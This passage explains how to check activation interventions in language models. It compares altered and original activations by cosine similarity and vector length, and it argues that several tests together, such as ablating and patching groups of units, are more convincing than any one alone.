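One precaution is to measure how unusual the altered activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares them with the originals for three kinds of intervention. The cosine similarity was always above 0.99, and the vector's length changed by at most about 10%. Vectors from different ordinary inputs varied in length by about as much, but their cosine similarity was usually above 0.997, so a value just above 0.99 could still be unusual. Both measures also describe the whole vector, so they can miss a large change in a few units.

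Such measurements cannot separate harmless changes from harmful ones, because both move activations away from their normal range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that, in real networks, researchers do not know in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Several tests together are therefore more convincing than any one alone. If the model uses a group of units for a concept, removing the whole group should damage outputs that depend on the concept more than other outputs. Replacing the group's activations with values from a real input that contains the concept should push the output towards that concept, and an equally large change to other units should have less effect.
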